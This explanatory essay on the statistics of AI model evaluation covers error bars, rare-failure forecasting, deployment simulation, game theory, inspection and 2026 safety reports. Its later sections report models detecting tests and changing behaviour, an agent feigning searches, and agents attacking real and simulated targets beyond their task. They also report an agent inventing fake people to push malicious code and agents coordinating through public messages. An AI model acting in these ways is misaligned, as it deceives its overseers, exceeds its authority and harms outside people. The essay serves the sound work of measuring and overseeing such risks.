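Most tests of language models are not clean. Developers report scores on an evaluation, which is a list of questions with known answers. If the model is deterministic and the list is fixed, the score is the same every time, so a margin of error may seem odd.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, justifies the margin by treating the questions as random draws from a much larger population that nobody has written down. The developer wants to know how the model would do on that population, and another draw would have given a different score. So the uncertainty comes from the choice of questions, as it does from the draw in the urn model. If the model gets a share s of n questions right, the standard error of the score is

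$$\sqrt{\frac{s(1-s)}{n}}$$

and a range of about two standard errors either side gives 95% confidence. A score of 90% on 1,000 questions comes with a margin of about 1.9 points. With a perfect score the formula gives a margin of zero, which is obviously wrong, and the developer should go back to the 3/p rule.

This formula assumes that the questions are independent, and they often aren't. The 2,500 questions in one mathematics test are 250 problems, each in ten languages, and a model that fails a problem in French will probably fail it in German. Miller corrects for this by adding the correlations within each group of related questions. With Anthropic models, the correction raised the standard error on that test from 0.86 to 1.62 points, so the 2,500 questions give about as much precision as 700 independent ones. On a reading test with many questions about each passage, the standard error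 tripled. The same applies to clean tests. If the developer's 3,000 runs are 300 problems in ten languages, and each problem passes or fails in all ten together, she has only 300 independent draws and can claim a failure rate below 1 in 100, not 1 in 1,000.

When a model samples its answers, the random sampling adds a second source of uncertainty. The developer can reduce it by asking each question several times and averaging the results. In Miller's example, where difficulty varies evenly from impossible to trivial, asking each question twice removes a third of the total variance, and asking four times removes half. Repetition can remove at most two thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions.

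Setting the temperature to zero avoids the second source entirely. Miller advises against this, and his example shows that making a model deterministic need not make its score more certain. In it, the model's probability of answering correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across a set of true-or-false questions. At temperature 0 each question becomes a certain success or a certain failure, so the variance from the choice of questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. That equals the total variance of asking each question once at temperature 1, but at temperature 0 the developer can't reduce it by asking again.

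### Learning from near misses

A clean run doesn't show how close the model came to failing. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to measure this by estimating each prompt's elicitation probability, the share of sampled answers that show some unwanted behaviour. If a model refuses a dangerous request 99 times in 100, the elicitation probability is 1%, but a single test would very likely come out clean.

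Littlewood and Strigini note that mechanical designs have identifiable stresses, such as load, so an engineer can build a part to withstand more stress than it will meet in use. Ordinary software fails on particular, non-obvious combinations of events, so engineers usually can't tell from a passed test how close the software is to failing. The probabilities inside a language model give at least a rough measure of how close it is.

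Jones and colleagues are mainly interested in the worst prompts. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds, which is roughly what the worst of n prompts will reach. They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, −log(−log p). Extreme-value theory, the mathematics of unusually large values, gives some reason to expect that the highest scores rise in a straight line with log n. In terms of Q, this means

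$$-\log Q(n)=C\,n^{-k}$$

for some constants C and k. They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst of 100 prompts has an elicitation probability of 10^−6, and the worst of 1,000 has 10^−4. The exponent's magnitude has shrunk by a third, from 6 to 4, and the formula predicts that each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts will shrink it by a third again.

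| Number of prompts | Elicitation probability of the worst one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

A developer who ran each of the 1,000 prompts once would almost certainly have seen nothing wrong.

To check such forecasts, the researchers needed cases where they knew the answer. They had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemical or biological substances. They split the prompts into small test sets and large "deployment" sets, then used the small sets to predict how bad the worst prompt in the large sets would be. To save computing time, they mostly measured the probability of one particular harmful sentence, which takes a single calculation and no sampling.

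Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across all the combinations of sizes tested, 72% were. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores and not just the highest, did worse and underestimated the danger in 72% of cases, against 34% for the main method. The main method's average error was still 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers all the combinations of sizes, the 28% of forecasts that missed by more than a factor of ten must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average.

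They also asked questions about a model's own conduct, such as whether it would resist being shut down, using 100,000 different sets of instructions that assigned it various jobs. Their forecast of the model's highest probability of choosing the bad option was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. Forecasts matter most when no instructions in the test made the bad option the more likely choice. In those cases, their forecast was off by 0.14 and the simpler method by 0.18.

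Jones and colleagues acknowledge that a line through ten points depends heavily on which prompts were in the test, and that the test may be too small to show how the extremes behave. They did not check any forecast at the scale of billions of prompts, where developers would most like to use one. The method also needs test prompts that come close to triggering the failure. If a flaw acts only on a particular date, like the leap-year fault, every prompt without that date may have an elicitation probability of practically zero, and the ten highest scores will show no sign of the flaw.

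### Forecasts from real conversations

A more direct approach is to test the new model on what people asked the old one. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, describe how they do this at OpenAI. They take conversations from a previous model with the users' identities removed, cut each one off after a randomly chosen user message, and have the new model write the next reply. Another model then grades the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. The share of replies that show each kind is the forecast of how often it will occur after release. Once the model is released, the researchers grade real conversations in the same way to see how accurate the forecast was.

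The researchers used about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. When the rate of a kind of misbehaviour changed by at least half from one model to the next, the method correctly predicted the direction of the change 84% of the time. But for GPT-5.4, the only release where the researchers fixed their forecasts before looking at the outcomes, the method was no more accurate on average than assuming that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. It was closer in 11 of 20 categories. Its advantage was in the 11 categories that changed most, where it was closer in 8.

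The researchers' worst prediction was for what they call calculator hacking, in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of this error to differences between the simulation and the real service, differences they consider fixable. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the service, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5.

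They also looked for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody had listed. A search through 700,000 conversations can miss something that happens only once, so they assumed it would find anything that happened at least ten times. Allowing for up to ten new kinds, they could rule out, with 95% confidence, any new kind more common than about 1 in 35,000. The 3/p rule would have given 1 in 233,000 for the same number of conversations, so when failures are hard to spot, the rule becomes more like 20/p. Even a test this large would probably miss much rarer failures. Williams and colleagues mention a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations, and a simulation of one million would have only about a 10% probability of containing it.

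Agents are harder to simulate, because what an agent does next depends on files and services that have changed since the original run. For coding agents, the researchers gave a second model a copy of the code as it stood at the time and a record of what the real tools had returned, and had it imitate the tools. They showed another model one real record and one simulated record and asked which was real. It chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, about what guessing would give.

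OpenAI now uses the method in its safety reviews before release, according to *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026). In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI reports that the model drew roughly half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as its earlier model, Sol, in a simulation on more than 54,000 internal coding tasks.

### Where the test inputs come from

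All these methods assume that the test inputs come from the same source as the inputs in real use. Jones and colleagues build this assumption into their definitions. Williams and colleagues say their forecasts hold only for the traffic they sampled, which left out business customers and conversations with attached files. Miller's error bars describe the population the questions represent, so a narrow margin on exam questions is no evidence about how the model handles customer complaints.

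The match doesn't have to be perfect. Write w_test(d) and w_use(d) for how often input d occurs in testing and in use. If no input is more than c times as common in use as in testing, then

$$\sum_{d\ \text{fails}}w_{\text{use}}(d)\;\le\;c\sum_{d\ \text{fails}}w_{\text{test}}(d)$$

so the failure rate in use is at most c times the rate in testing. With c = 5, the 3,000 clean runs support a claim of 1 in 200 instead of 1 in 1,000. But the inequality gives no protection against inputs that never occur in testing. If these make up 2% of real use, all of them could fail, and the overall rate could be slightly above 2%, however many clean tests the developer has run.

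Williams and colleagues have some evidence about how much a mismatch matters in practice. When they replaced their recent conversations with a public collection from 2023 and 2024, the average error rose only from a factor of 1.75 to a factor of 2.44. This is encouraging, but both sets consist of ordinary chats with ChatGPT. They warn against expecting the same result when a new model has new abilities, because people will then ask for things that the old conversations don't contain. Even while a single model was in service, the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more over time than it did between successive models.

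A developer can also study very rare failures by deliberately skewing the inputs and correcting for it afterwards, as Williams and colleagues suggest. Suppose she is sure that a certain failure can occur only in conversations about medicines, which make up 1% of use. If she runs all 3,000 tests on such conversations and sees no failure, she can claim a rate below 1 in 1,000 for them, and so below 1 in 100,000 overall. She would have needed 300,000 clean runs to claim this if she had drawn from all conversations. This result depends on her being right about where the failure can occur. It also depends on conversations about medicines staying at 1% of use, which she cannot count on if somebody discovers the failure and sets out to cause it.

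## What changes when someone chooses the inputs or reacts to the test

Suppose a model has a million possible inputs and fails on only one of them. If users pick inputs at random, each use has a one in a million probability of failing, and 10,000 uses have about a 1% probability of producing any failure. Someone who wants the model to fail can try the inputs one after another. He needs about half a million tries on average and never more than a million, or far fewer if he can tell when he is getting close. Once he has found the input that fails, he can cause the failure as often as he likes.

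### One model, two failure rates

The same model fails on one in a million requests from random users and on 100% of the searcher's requests once he has found an input that causes a failure. As with the billing program at the airport, the failure rate depends on both the model and its users. If the searcher sends just one in every 10,000 requests, the overall rate is about a hundred times what it was without him.

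Clean tests help little here, even with the earlier correction for a mismatch between testing and use. The searcher makes the failing input a million times as common in use as in testing, so 3,000 clean runs are no evidence of how the model will perform against him.

The searcher succeeds because the same input always causes the failure. Imagine another model that fails once in a million uses, on average, because of a physically random event that doesn't depend on the input. Ordinary users could not tell the two models apart, but a searcher would learn nothing from a failure of the random one and would have to wait, on average, another million uses for the next. So a developer can treat a hidden flaw as chance only when nobody is looking for it.

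This changes the release decision. Suppose she loses 100 as soon as anyone causes the failure. Release is then worth about +8.9 with 10,000 random uses and no searcher, but −100 with a searcher who is sure to succeed. She breaks even if there is about an 8% chance that such a searcher turns up, so she now has to estimate how likely people are to search for the failure as well as how likely the model is to fail in random use.

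Developers search for failures too, and their results are easy to misread as frequencies. Williams and colleagues compared their random sample of conversations with a standard set of prompts that OpenAI had chosen because they made earlier models misbehave. They used both to predict whether each kind of forbidden content would become more or less common in a new model. Among the kinds whose rate changed by at least half, predictions from the random sample were right about the direction 92% of the time. Predictions from the chosen prompts were right 54% of the time, little better than guessing. The chosen prompts are still worth running because they show how the model behaves in the cases that someone looking for failures would try.

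### A lottery that nobody held

A person who misuses a model also reacts to what he expects the developer to do, which makes it harder to assign a probability to his behaviour. Game theory, the study of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, has a standard way to assign one.

Suppose a customer asks the developer for access to her model, and she can give him an open version or a guarded one. He is either a researcher or a misuser. He knows which, but she doesn't. A misuser can do more harm if he has prepared beforehand, and she can't see whether he has. Her payoffs are:

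| | Researcher | Misuser who has prepared | Misuser who has not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open version | +10 | −100 | −60 |
| Guarded version | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A misuser gains 4 from the open version if he has prepared, 2 if he hasn't, and nothing from the guarded one. Preparing costs him 1, so it is worthwhile only if he thinks he will probably get the open version. For her, the value of giving out the open version depends on her credence that the customer is a misuser:

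| Her credence in a misuser | Value if misusers prepare | Value if they don't |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | +4.5 | +6.5 |
| 12% | −3.2 | +1.6 |
| 20% | −12 | −4 |

If her credence is 5%, she should choose the open version whatever misusers do, and if it is 20%, she should choose the guarded one. At 12%, her best choice depends on whether a misuser has prepared. But he has to guess her credence before he can decide whether to prepare, so she has to guess what he guesses about her. He then has to guess what she guesses about his guess, and so on without end.

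The economist John Harsanyi found a way to stop this regress in *Games with Incomplete Information Played by "Bayesian" Players, I-III* (1967), by having the players treat the game as if it began with a lottery. "Nature" draws the customer from a population with a known share of misusers. The customer sees the result and the developer doesn't, but both know the odds. If the share is 5%, a misuser can work out that the developer will choose the open version, so he prepares, and she can expect +4.5.

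No such lottery took place, and the customer was a misuser or a researcher before she heard of him. Harsanyi justifies the lottery on Bayesian grounds. A player uses credences in a decision as she would use known odds, so her choice is the same whether or not the lottery was real. He adds that this makes the two games equivalent only for the player who holds those probabilities. Other players may see the situation differently.

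The main objection here is that both players have to know the same odds, which economists call a common prior, and it isn't clear why they would. Morris (1995), in *The Common Prior Assumption in Economic Theory*, asks why economists let people have their own preferences but not their own probabilities, when Savage's theory derives both separately for each person. In the example, the developer might put the share of misusers at 5% while a misuser believes she puts it at 20%. The misuser therefore expects the guarded version and doesn't prepare, so release is worth 6.5 to her rather than the 4.5 the lottery predicts.

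A common prior also rules out a kind of disagreement that real engineers often have. If two engineers start from the same prior, reason perfectly, and have common knowledge of each other's credences (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), one can't hold 5% while the other holds 20%.

In *Games with Incomplete Information Played by ‘Bayesian’ Players, Part III*, Harsanyi allows for games without a common prior, which he calls inconsistent, but he prefers to assume a common prior unless there are special reasons against it. Lipman's (2003) *Finite Order Implications of Common Priors* makes this assumption look less demanding. Lipman considers people who start from different priors but agree about what is possible. He proves that for any finite number of levels of "what she thinks he thinks", some model with a common prior gives exactly the same beliefs up to that level.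 So a developer who reasons only three or four levels deep could never find out that there was no common prior.

She still doesn't know the share of misusers. If she has a million customers, she can estimate it by investigating a sample. But if she has only one, of a kind she has never met, the population in Harsanyi's lottery is imaginary and the 5% is only her credence.

### Apparent dice

Suppose both players know that the share is 12%. If she gives out the open version, misusers will prepare. If they prepare, she should switch to the guarded version, but then they should stop preparing, and she should switch back. So no pair of definite choices is stable. The outcome is stable only if she chooses the open version half the time and misusers prepare a third of the time. At those rates the open version is worth 0 to her, the same as the guarded one, and a misuser gets 1 on average whether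 he prepares or not.

It seems odd that people with no reason to prefer one option would mix them in precisely these proportions, but Harsanyi showed in 1973 that they needn't be choosing at random. Game Theory 101's *The Purification Theorem* gives the steps, which can be applied to this example. Suppose the cost of preparing varies slightly between misusers, say from 0.9 to 1.1, and each knows only his own. Only those with a cost below about 0.97 prepare. Each has a definite reason for his choice, but the developer can't see the costs, so to her misusers seem to prepare at random one time in three. Small differences in her own costs, which only she knows, can settle her choice in the same way. As all these differences shrink towards zero, the proportions approach exactly a half and a third. Harsanyi proved that this works for almost every game of this kind.

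The result resembles Poincaré's wheel, where small differences in the push produce a steady frequency of red. But the wheel stops at red half the time no matter how people bet, whereas misusers will change how often they prepare as soon as the developer changes her policy.

### Models that recognise tests

A model has the same weights in a test as in real use, but its input is different. A test prompt may look like an exam question or mention files that no real project would contain, and these signs can change how the model responds. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for a model's ability to tell tests from real use.

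Recent models are good at telling tests from real conversations. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 746 records of both kinds and asked which were which. Given one record of each kind, the models would rank the test as more test-like between 76% and 89% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The newest model from each of three leading companies did better than its predecessors. Williams and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9% of the runs in every group of traditional tests as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. Many of the real conversations it mislabelled involved users who were trying out the model or asking for help with school assignments.

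Models can recognise a test when asked, yet not consider whether they are being tested unless someone asks. Researchers therefore also read the reasoning that some models write out before they answer. Li and colleagues cite a report from Anthropic in which mentions of being tested rose from 20% to 80% of such reasoning during the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. A model might also recognise a test without mentioning it. Kumari reports in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic thinks its models may notice tests more consistently than researchers believe.

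If recognising a test changes how often the model fails, the measured failure rate will be wrong. Suppose the model takes a share a of test runs and a share b of real runs to be tests. It fails at rate f when it takes a run to be a test and at rate g when it doesn't. Then

$$\text{measured rate}-\text{true rate}=(a-b)(f-g)$$

With a at 99%, b at 5%, f at zero and g at 1%, the developer measures a failure rate of 0.01% when the true rate is 0.95%. More runs don't help, because they only give her a more precise estimate of the wrong number. Fixing the seed doesn't help either. Every run could be perfectly repeatable and the gap would be the same, since it comes from a difference in the inputs. (The 99% and 5% are close to what Williams and colleagues found when they asked the model directly. A model that nobody asks may notice less often.)

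In an extreme case, the model detects every test, and the flaw shows up only in runs it doesn't classify as tests. A flawed model is then as likely to pass as a sound one, so passing any number of tests leaves the developer's 5% credence in the flaw unchanged.

The evidence that awareness changes behaviour is more mixed. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, then added one line saying the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour and left everything else the same. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 took the shortcut in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. The previous version, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, and these figures come from a single task. But *Value Leakage* (2026) describes a similar experiment on how models' own values bias their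 answers, in which an explicit note about evaluation reduced the bias in almost all the models.

Anthropic suppressed the internal activity in Claude Opus 4.6 that seems to represent being in a test. According to the company's report on the model, which thezvi quotes in *Claude Opus 4.6*, this modestly increased some kinds of bad behaviour, including cooperation with misuse. The company's tests may therefore have made the model look somewhat safer than it is. Anthropic offers another explanation, that the model may spot misuse partly by wondering whether a request is a test. If so, it would do the same with real misusers.

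Models can also do worse in a test than in real work. Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026) reports a study by Joy Hsu and Sam Arnesen, which OpenAI cites, of whether coding agents respect warnings. All six models did worse in the test than in comparable real work, by 10 to 37 percentage points. They mentioned being tested far more often in the test than in real work, but their success depended most on what they thought the test measured. They succeeded 61% of the time when they correctly guessed that it was about respecting warnings, but only 23% of the time when they thought it was about resisting malicious instructions. Hsu and Arnesen caution that they could match tests to real cases only approximately.

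Unrealistic tests can also exaggerate danger. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) mentions tests of Google's Gemini agents in which more realistic settings and fewer nudges towards misbehaviour cut the measured rate of sabotage to nearly zero. So a developer who finds that her model recognises tests can't assume that its true failure rate is higher than the measured rate.

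According to the formula, bringing a close to b would reduce the error in either direction. When Williams and colleagues replayed real conversations, the share that the model took for tests was within a factor of 2.6 of the share in real use. If b is 5% and a is 14%, the developer in the example measures 0.86%, close to the true 0.95%.

### Chance that the planner makes

A planner can also introduce chance herself. Raiffa's coin gave a bettor even odds whatever the urn contained. Similarly, a developer who picks cases to examine at random knows the odds of the selection even if she knows nothing about the model or its users.

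The simplest use is to review real conversations. Suppose the developer picks 3,000 at random from last month's million and finds no failures. By the 3/p rule, she can be 95% confident that fewer than 1 in 1,000 of that month's conversations failed. She doesn't have to assume that failures are independent or that the operational profile is stable, because all the randomness comes from how she picked the sample. The model can't behave differently in the conversations she reviews, since she picks them after they have ended. The result still depends on her reviewers noticing failures, and it applies only to last month. If just one conversation was disastrous, her sample had only a 0.3% chance of including it.

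Random assignment helps a developer compare two versions of a model. *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026), which describes a system for checking business AI, recommends giving a new version perhaps 10% of live traffic, leaving the rest to the old one, and switching back automatically if results get worse. If users choose their own version, the comparison can be badly misleading. Suppose both versions fail on 1% of easy requests and 5% of hard ones. If half the requests from volunteers for the new version are hard, compared with a tenth of everyone else's, the new version will fail 3% of the time and the old one 1.4%, although they are equally good. If the developer assigns users at random, both versions get the same mix on average. *MetaRoute-Bench* (2026), on software that assigns tasks to AI agents, saves this kind of comparison for last, after replaying old traffic and running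 low-risk tasks.

Random inspection can also change what people do. Game theorists have studied it since the 1960s, initially to work out how to verify arms-control agreements. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys later uses in auditing and environmental surveillance. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence*, an inspection scheme deters people if they can expect to gain less by breaking the rules than by keeping them.

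Suppose a misuser gains 1 if the developer misses what he did and loses 9 if she catches him, for instance because she closes an account that he needs. If she checks a random share x of cases and always recognises misuse when she checks, he can expect

$$(1-x)\times 1-x\times 9=1-10x$$

At 5% he gains 0.5 on average. At 10% he gains nothing, and above that he loses. So she can remove his reason to misuse the model without looking at nine cases in ten. The share she needs depends heavily on the circumstances:

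| Misuser's situation | Share of cases she must check |
|---|---|
| Gains 1 or loses 9 | 10% |
| The same, but reviewers recognise only half the misuse they check | 20% |
| Gains 1 or loses 1, because a new account is easy to get | 50% |
| Gains 90 or loses 9, because he badly wants to do harm | 91% |

These figures assume that he can't predict which cases she will check. If she checks every tenth case and he works out the pattern, he can use the other nine with no chance of getting caught, even though she still checks 10%. She can prevent this without physical randomness by using a pseudorandom generator with a secret seed. The seed determines in advance which cases she will check, but as long as he can't work it out, he faces the same odds as with real dice.

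He also decides by his own estimate of x. If she checks 10% of cases but he believes she checks 2%, he will go ahead, so she should announce the rate and let people see that she keeps to it. Keeping to it may be hard once the checks work, because when nobody misuses the model, every check comes back clean and the reviewers look like a waste of money. But if she stops paying them, misuse becomes profitable again.

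Inspection can't deter a flaw in the weights, because the flaw doesn't change in response to the risk of detection. Random checks can still reveal it, but only after it has caused a failure in one of the cases the inspector picks.

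## How developers report and act on unpredictable model behaviour

In 2026 AI companies and government testers published a good deal about models that did things nobody had asked them to do. Their statements are either frequencies ("10 of 122 runs"), judgements about an existing model ("very low risk"), or requirements that don't mention probability (for example, that safeguards must prevent a certain kind of attack). A release decision can draw on all three, but the companies rarely explain how they combine them.

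### Ten runs out of 122

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests advanced models. Its *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July test in which agents had to solve a hacking challenge on a simulated network. AISI had deliberately given them internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. In 10 of the 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented fake people to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and AISI has found no evidence of real harm.

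Ten in 122 is 8.2%, but that is not the failure rate of any model. AISI was running seven models, and its counts imply very different rates:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned action | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 43 | 9 | 21% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 35 | 1 | 3% |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0% |

The zero count for the five other models is weak evidence because each had only about nine runs. A model that misbehaved in a quarter of its runs would still show no misbehaviour in nine runs 7.5% of the time.

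The prompts also varied, partly by accident. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe it could solve the challenge only by going beyond the task. AISI thinks nearly impossible tasks make models more likely to break rules, but some agents broke rules even when they had everything they needed.

The runs were also not independent. One agent left public messages on the code-sharing site GitHub, offering to work with other agents on the same challenge and explaining how to reuse the accounts it had set up. Later agents found and used those accounts. The urn model requires every run to begin from the same state. AISI had isolated the agents from its own systems, but they all had access to the same internet, where whatever earlier agents had left was still available. If the 43 runs of Mythos 5 had been independent, the 21% would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage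 points either side. Because the runs were linked, the margin is wider by an unknown amount. AISI reports that most of the 19 actions it catalogued came from one sustained effort by a single agent, and that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

Anthropic found similar clustering when it searched its own records for cases in which Claude had reached the internet during tests. Claude reviewed 9.2 million transcripts that a first scan had flagged. The search turned up the four incidents the company already knew about and nothing else as serious. All four came from evaluations built by the same outside partner, in which the model was told it had no internet connection but a misconfiguration gave it one. The overall rate of four in several million is therefore little help in predicting what will happen on the next run in a set-up like that partner's.

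### One model, five rates

AISI ran its next test, published on 28 September, entirely in simulation, again with the filters off. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026), GPT-6 Astra completed an attack on software outside the scope of its task in 29.2% of runs. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3%, and GPT-5.5 never did.

OpenAI had found the opposite. It built a test around difficult or impossible tasks, modelled on the July incident in which its agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face. ETV Bharat's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra, Its Most Advanced And Aligned AI Model Yet* (2026) reports that Sol went beyond its authority 48% of the time in this test and Astra never did. Astra also did better in OpenAI's simulation of internal coding work. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source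 Maintainers in Testing* reports 34 serious flags for Astra and 73 for Sol in 54,218 tasks. If the flags are independent, the gap of 39 is nearly four standard errors, so it is unlikely to be due to chance.

In July, Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026) reported that every model in AISI's cybersecurity evaluations had tried to cheat at least some of the time, and that Sol's rate was 12.6%. AISI counted any out-of-scope or forbidden action taken to achieve the goal as cheating.

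| What the tester counted | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Serious flags in simulated coding work (OpenAI) | 0.13% | 0.06% |
| Unsanctioned action on the real internet (AISI) | 2.9% | – |
| Completed attack outside the task's scope, in simulation (AISI) | 6.3% | 29.2% |
| Attempted cheating in cybersecurity tests (AISI) | 12.6% | – |
| Exceeding authority on hard or impossible tasks (OpenAI) | 48% | 0% |

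Sol's rates differ by a factor of more than 300. Some spread is expected because the tests count different things, but the reversal between the two models is harder to explain. Like the billing program at the airport, each model has a failure rate only for a particular mix of inputs.

Small details of the set-up also matter. Astra often asked for permission before attacking and got an automatic reply telling it to use its best judgement, which it sometimes took as a yes. A reply of "no" might well have lowered the rate. When AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope, Astra still occasionally attacked simulated internet targets. *OpenAI's Astra alignment claims are dubious*, a forum post, cites another AISI result, of up to 12%, for runs where it was unclear whether the internet was in scope.

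The post suggests that OpenAI trained away the failures it knew about and left the underlying tendency alone. It notes that less serious flags were almost exactly as common in Astra as in Sol. Socket adds that Astra was flagged more often for searching for passwords and other credentials. That fits the post's explanation, but it would also fit a model that has really improved at everyday coding and is still dangerous in a hacking exercise. The first row of the table matters most to a customer who wants help with code, and the third to someone who runs security tests with the filters off.

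AISI thinks the main limitation is that Astra may have noticed signs of a simulation and behaved differently. This could have made the measured rate too high or too low (see the previous section).

### Twelve out of twelve

Even a result that is the same on every attempt can be a poor guide to other cases. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no deliberately planted way in, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would break into it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts.

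If the runs were independent, 12 successes in 12 runs give 95% confidence that the model would break into this network at least 78% of the time. But for claims about company networks in general, AISI has a sample of one, and that network was unusual. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists what it lacked, including cloud services, real users and human or AI defenders. A misconfigured router also gave the models a better starting position than AISI had intended.

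Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned organisations not to read the result as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-defended network, but also told them to treat any analysis of cyber risk from 2025 or earlier as out of date. AISI's own failed prediction supports that advice. Experts who had spent months on the network were wrong about how long it would resist attack, so a credence about what the next model can do should probably cover a wider range of outcomes than feels natural, and should not go a year without revision.

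### What "very low" leaves out

In its risk report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic assesses the whole model for the risk of sabotage, meaning actions a model takes on its own that contribute significantly to a later catastrophe. The company argues that the overall risk is "very low but not negligible". This is a credence, since there is no series of catastrophes from which to calculate a frequency.

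Whether "very low" is low enough depends on the stakes. If release gains G when all goes well and loses L when it doesn't, the break-even probability is

$$p^*=\frac{G}{G+L}$$

The break-even probability of the loss is 1/11 when the loss is ten times the gain, as in the release example. It falls to about 1 in 1,000 when the loss is a thousand times the gain, and to about 1 in a million when it is a million times the gain. People could reasonably call 1%, 0.01% or 0.0001% "very low", but for a catastrophe the differences between them determine whether the risk is worth taking.

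A precise number can be worse than none, as the Therac-25's 10^−11 estimate was, so there is a case for using only words. But Anthropic could give an upper limit on the probability that it is confident in, or say how large a probability would have changed its decision, without pretending to know more than it does.

Many of these judgements also rest on a comparison with an earlier model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 starts from the company's verdict that Fable 5 posed very low alignment risk, then argues that Opus 5 is not more capable overall and shows no new worrying properties. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a critique on the same forum, describes a similar step for Opus 4.8. Anthropic wrote no new risk report for that model because it did not advance beyond the abilities of Mythos Preview.

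A less capable model can probably do less damage if it has a flaw. The comparison of abilities therefore limits L, and perhaps the probability that a flaw ever leads to a catastrophe, but it is no evidence that the flaw is absent. Anthropic relies on its other argument for that, which is that tests showed nothing new. The critique is mainly about this second argument. Its author does not think Opus 4.8 is unsafe, but doubts that the tests measure what they are supposed to measure. The model may recognise when it is being tested, and the models that grade its behaviour are very similar to it, so they may share its blind spots.

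Small doubts can also add up over a line of models. Suppose the first has a 1% probability of a serious flaw, and each successor has a 2% probability of picking up a new one that the comparison misses and that later models inherit. After five successors the probability is

$$1-0.99\times0.98^5\approx 10.5\%$$

which is above the developer's threshold of 1/11, although at every step the company could truthfully have said that it saw nothing new. Fresh evidence at each release keeps this from happening, as long as the tests can find the flaw.

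Judgements that a model is dangerous are easier to support than judgements that it is safe. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concludes that Astra meets the company's "critical" threshold for cybersecurity. Among other things, the model had built a complete attack that broke out of a web browser's protections and ran commands on the computer. One such success proves that the model has the ability, however often it fails on other attempts. But no single run can prove that a model will never misuse the ability, because that is a claim about every input it might receive.

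### Requirements without a probability

In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI also writes that its safeguards "must robustly prevent" malicious users from developing certain kinds of attack with the model. Read literally, this allows no failures, and no test could confirm that there are none. If "robustly" allows a few failures, somebody has to decide how many. OpenAI's requirements for training mostly avoid this difficulty by prescribing a process, as aviation's DO-178C does. The guidelines the company published on 29 September, summarised in The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, include tamper-proof records of what agents do, monitoring that can automatically pause a run before it does harm, and limits on how far a model may recognise tests before work on it has to stop.

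OpenAI describes safety cases as an "aspirational north star" for this work, and admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous for AI as for aviation or nuclear power. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. A safety case can therefore use both frequencies and judgements. It still needs a standard for "acceptably", which would have to include a probability, a worst case or a list of mandatory repairs.

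In November OpenAI described how it now moves a model from training to release. According to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), a model must pass a safety review before each new stage, and four layers of protection are meant to limit the damage if one of them fails. Like separately written programs, the layers protect better if they fail independently.

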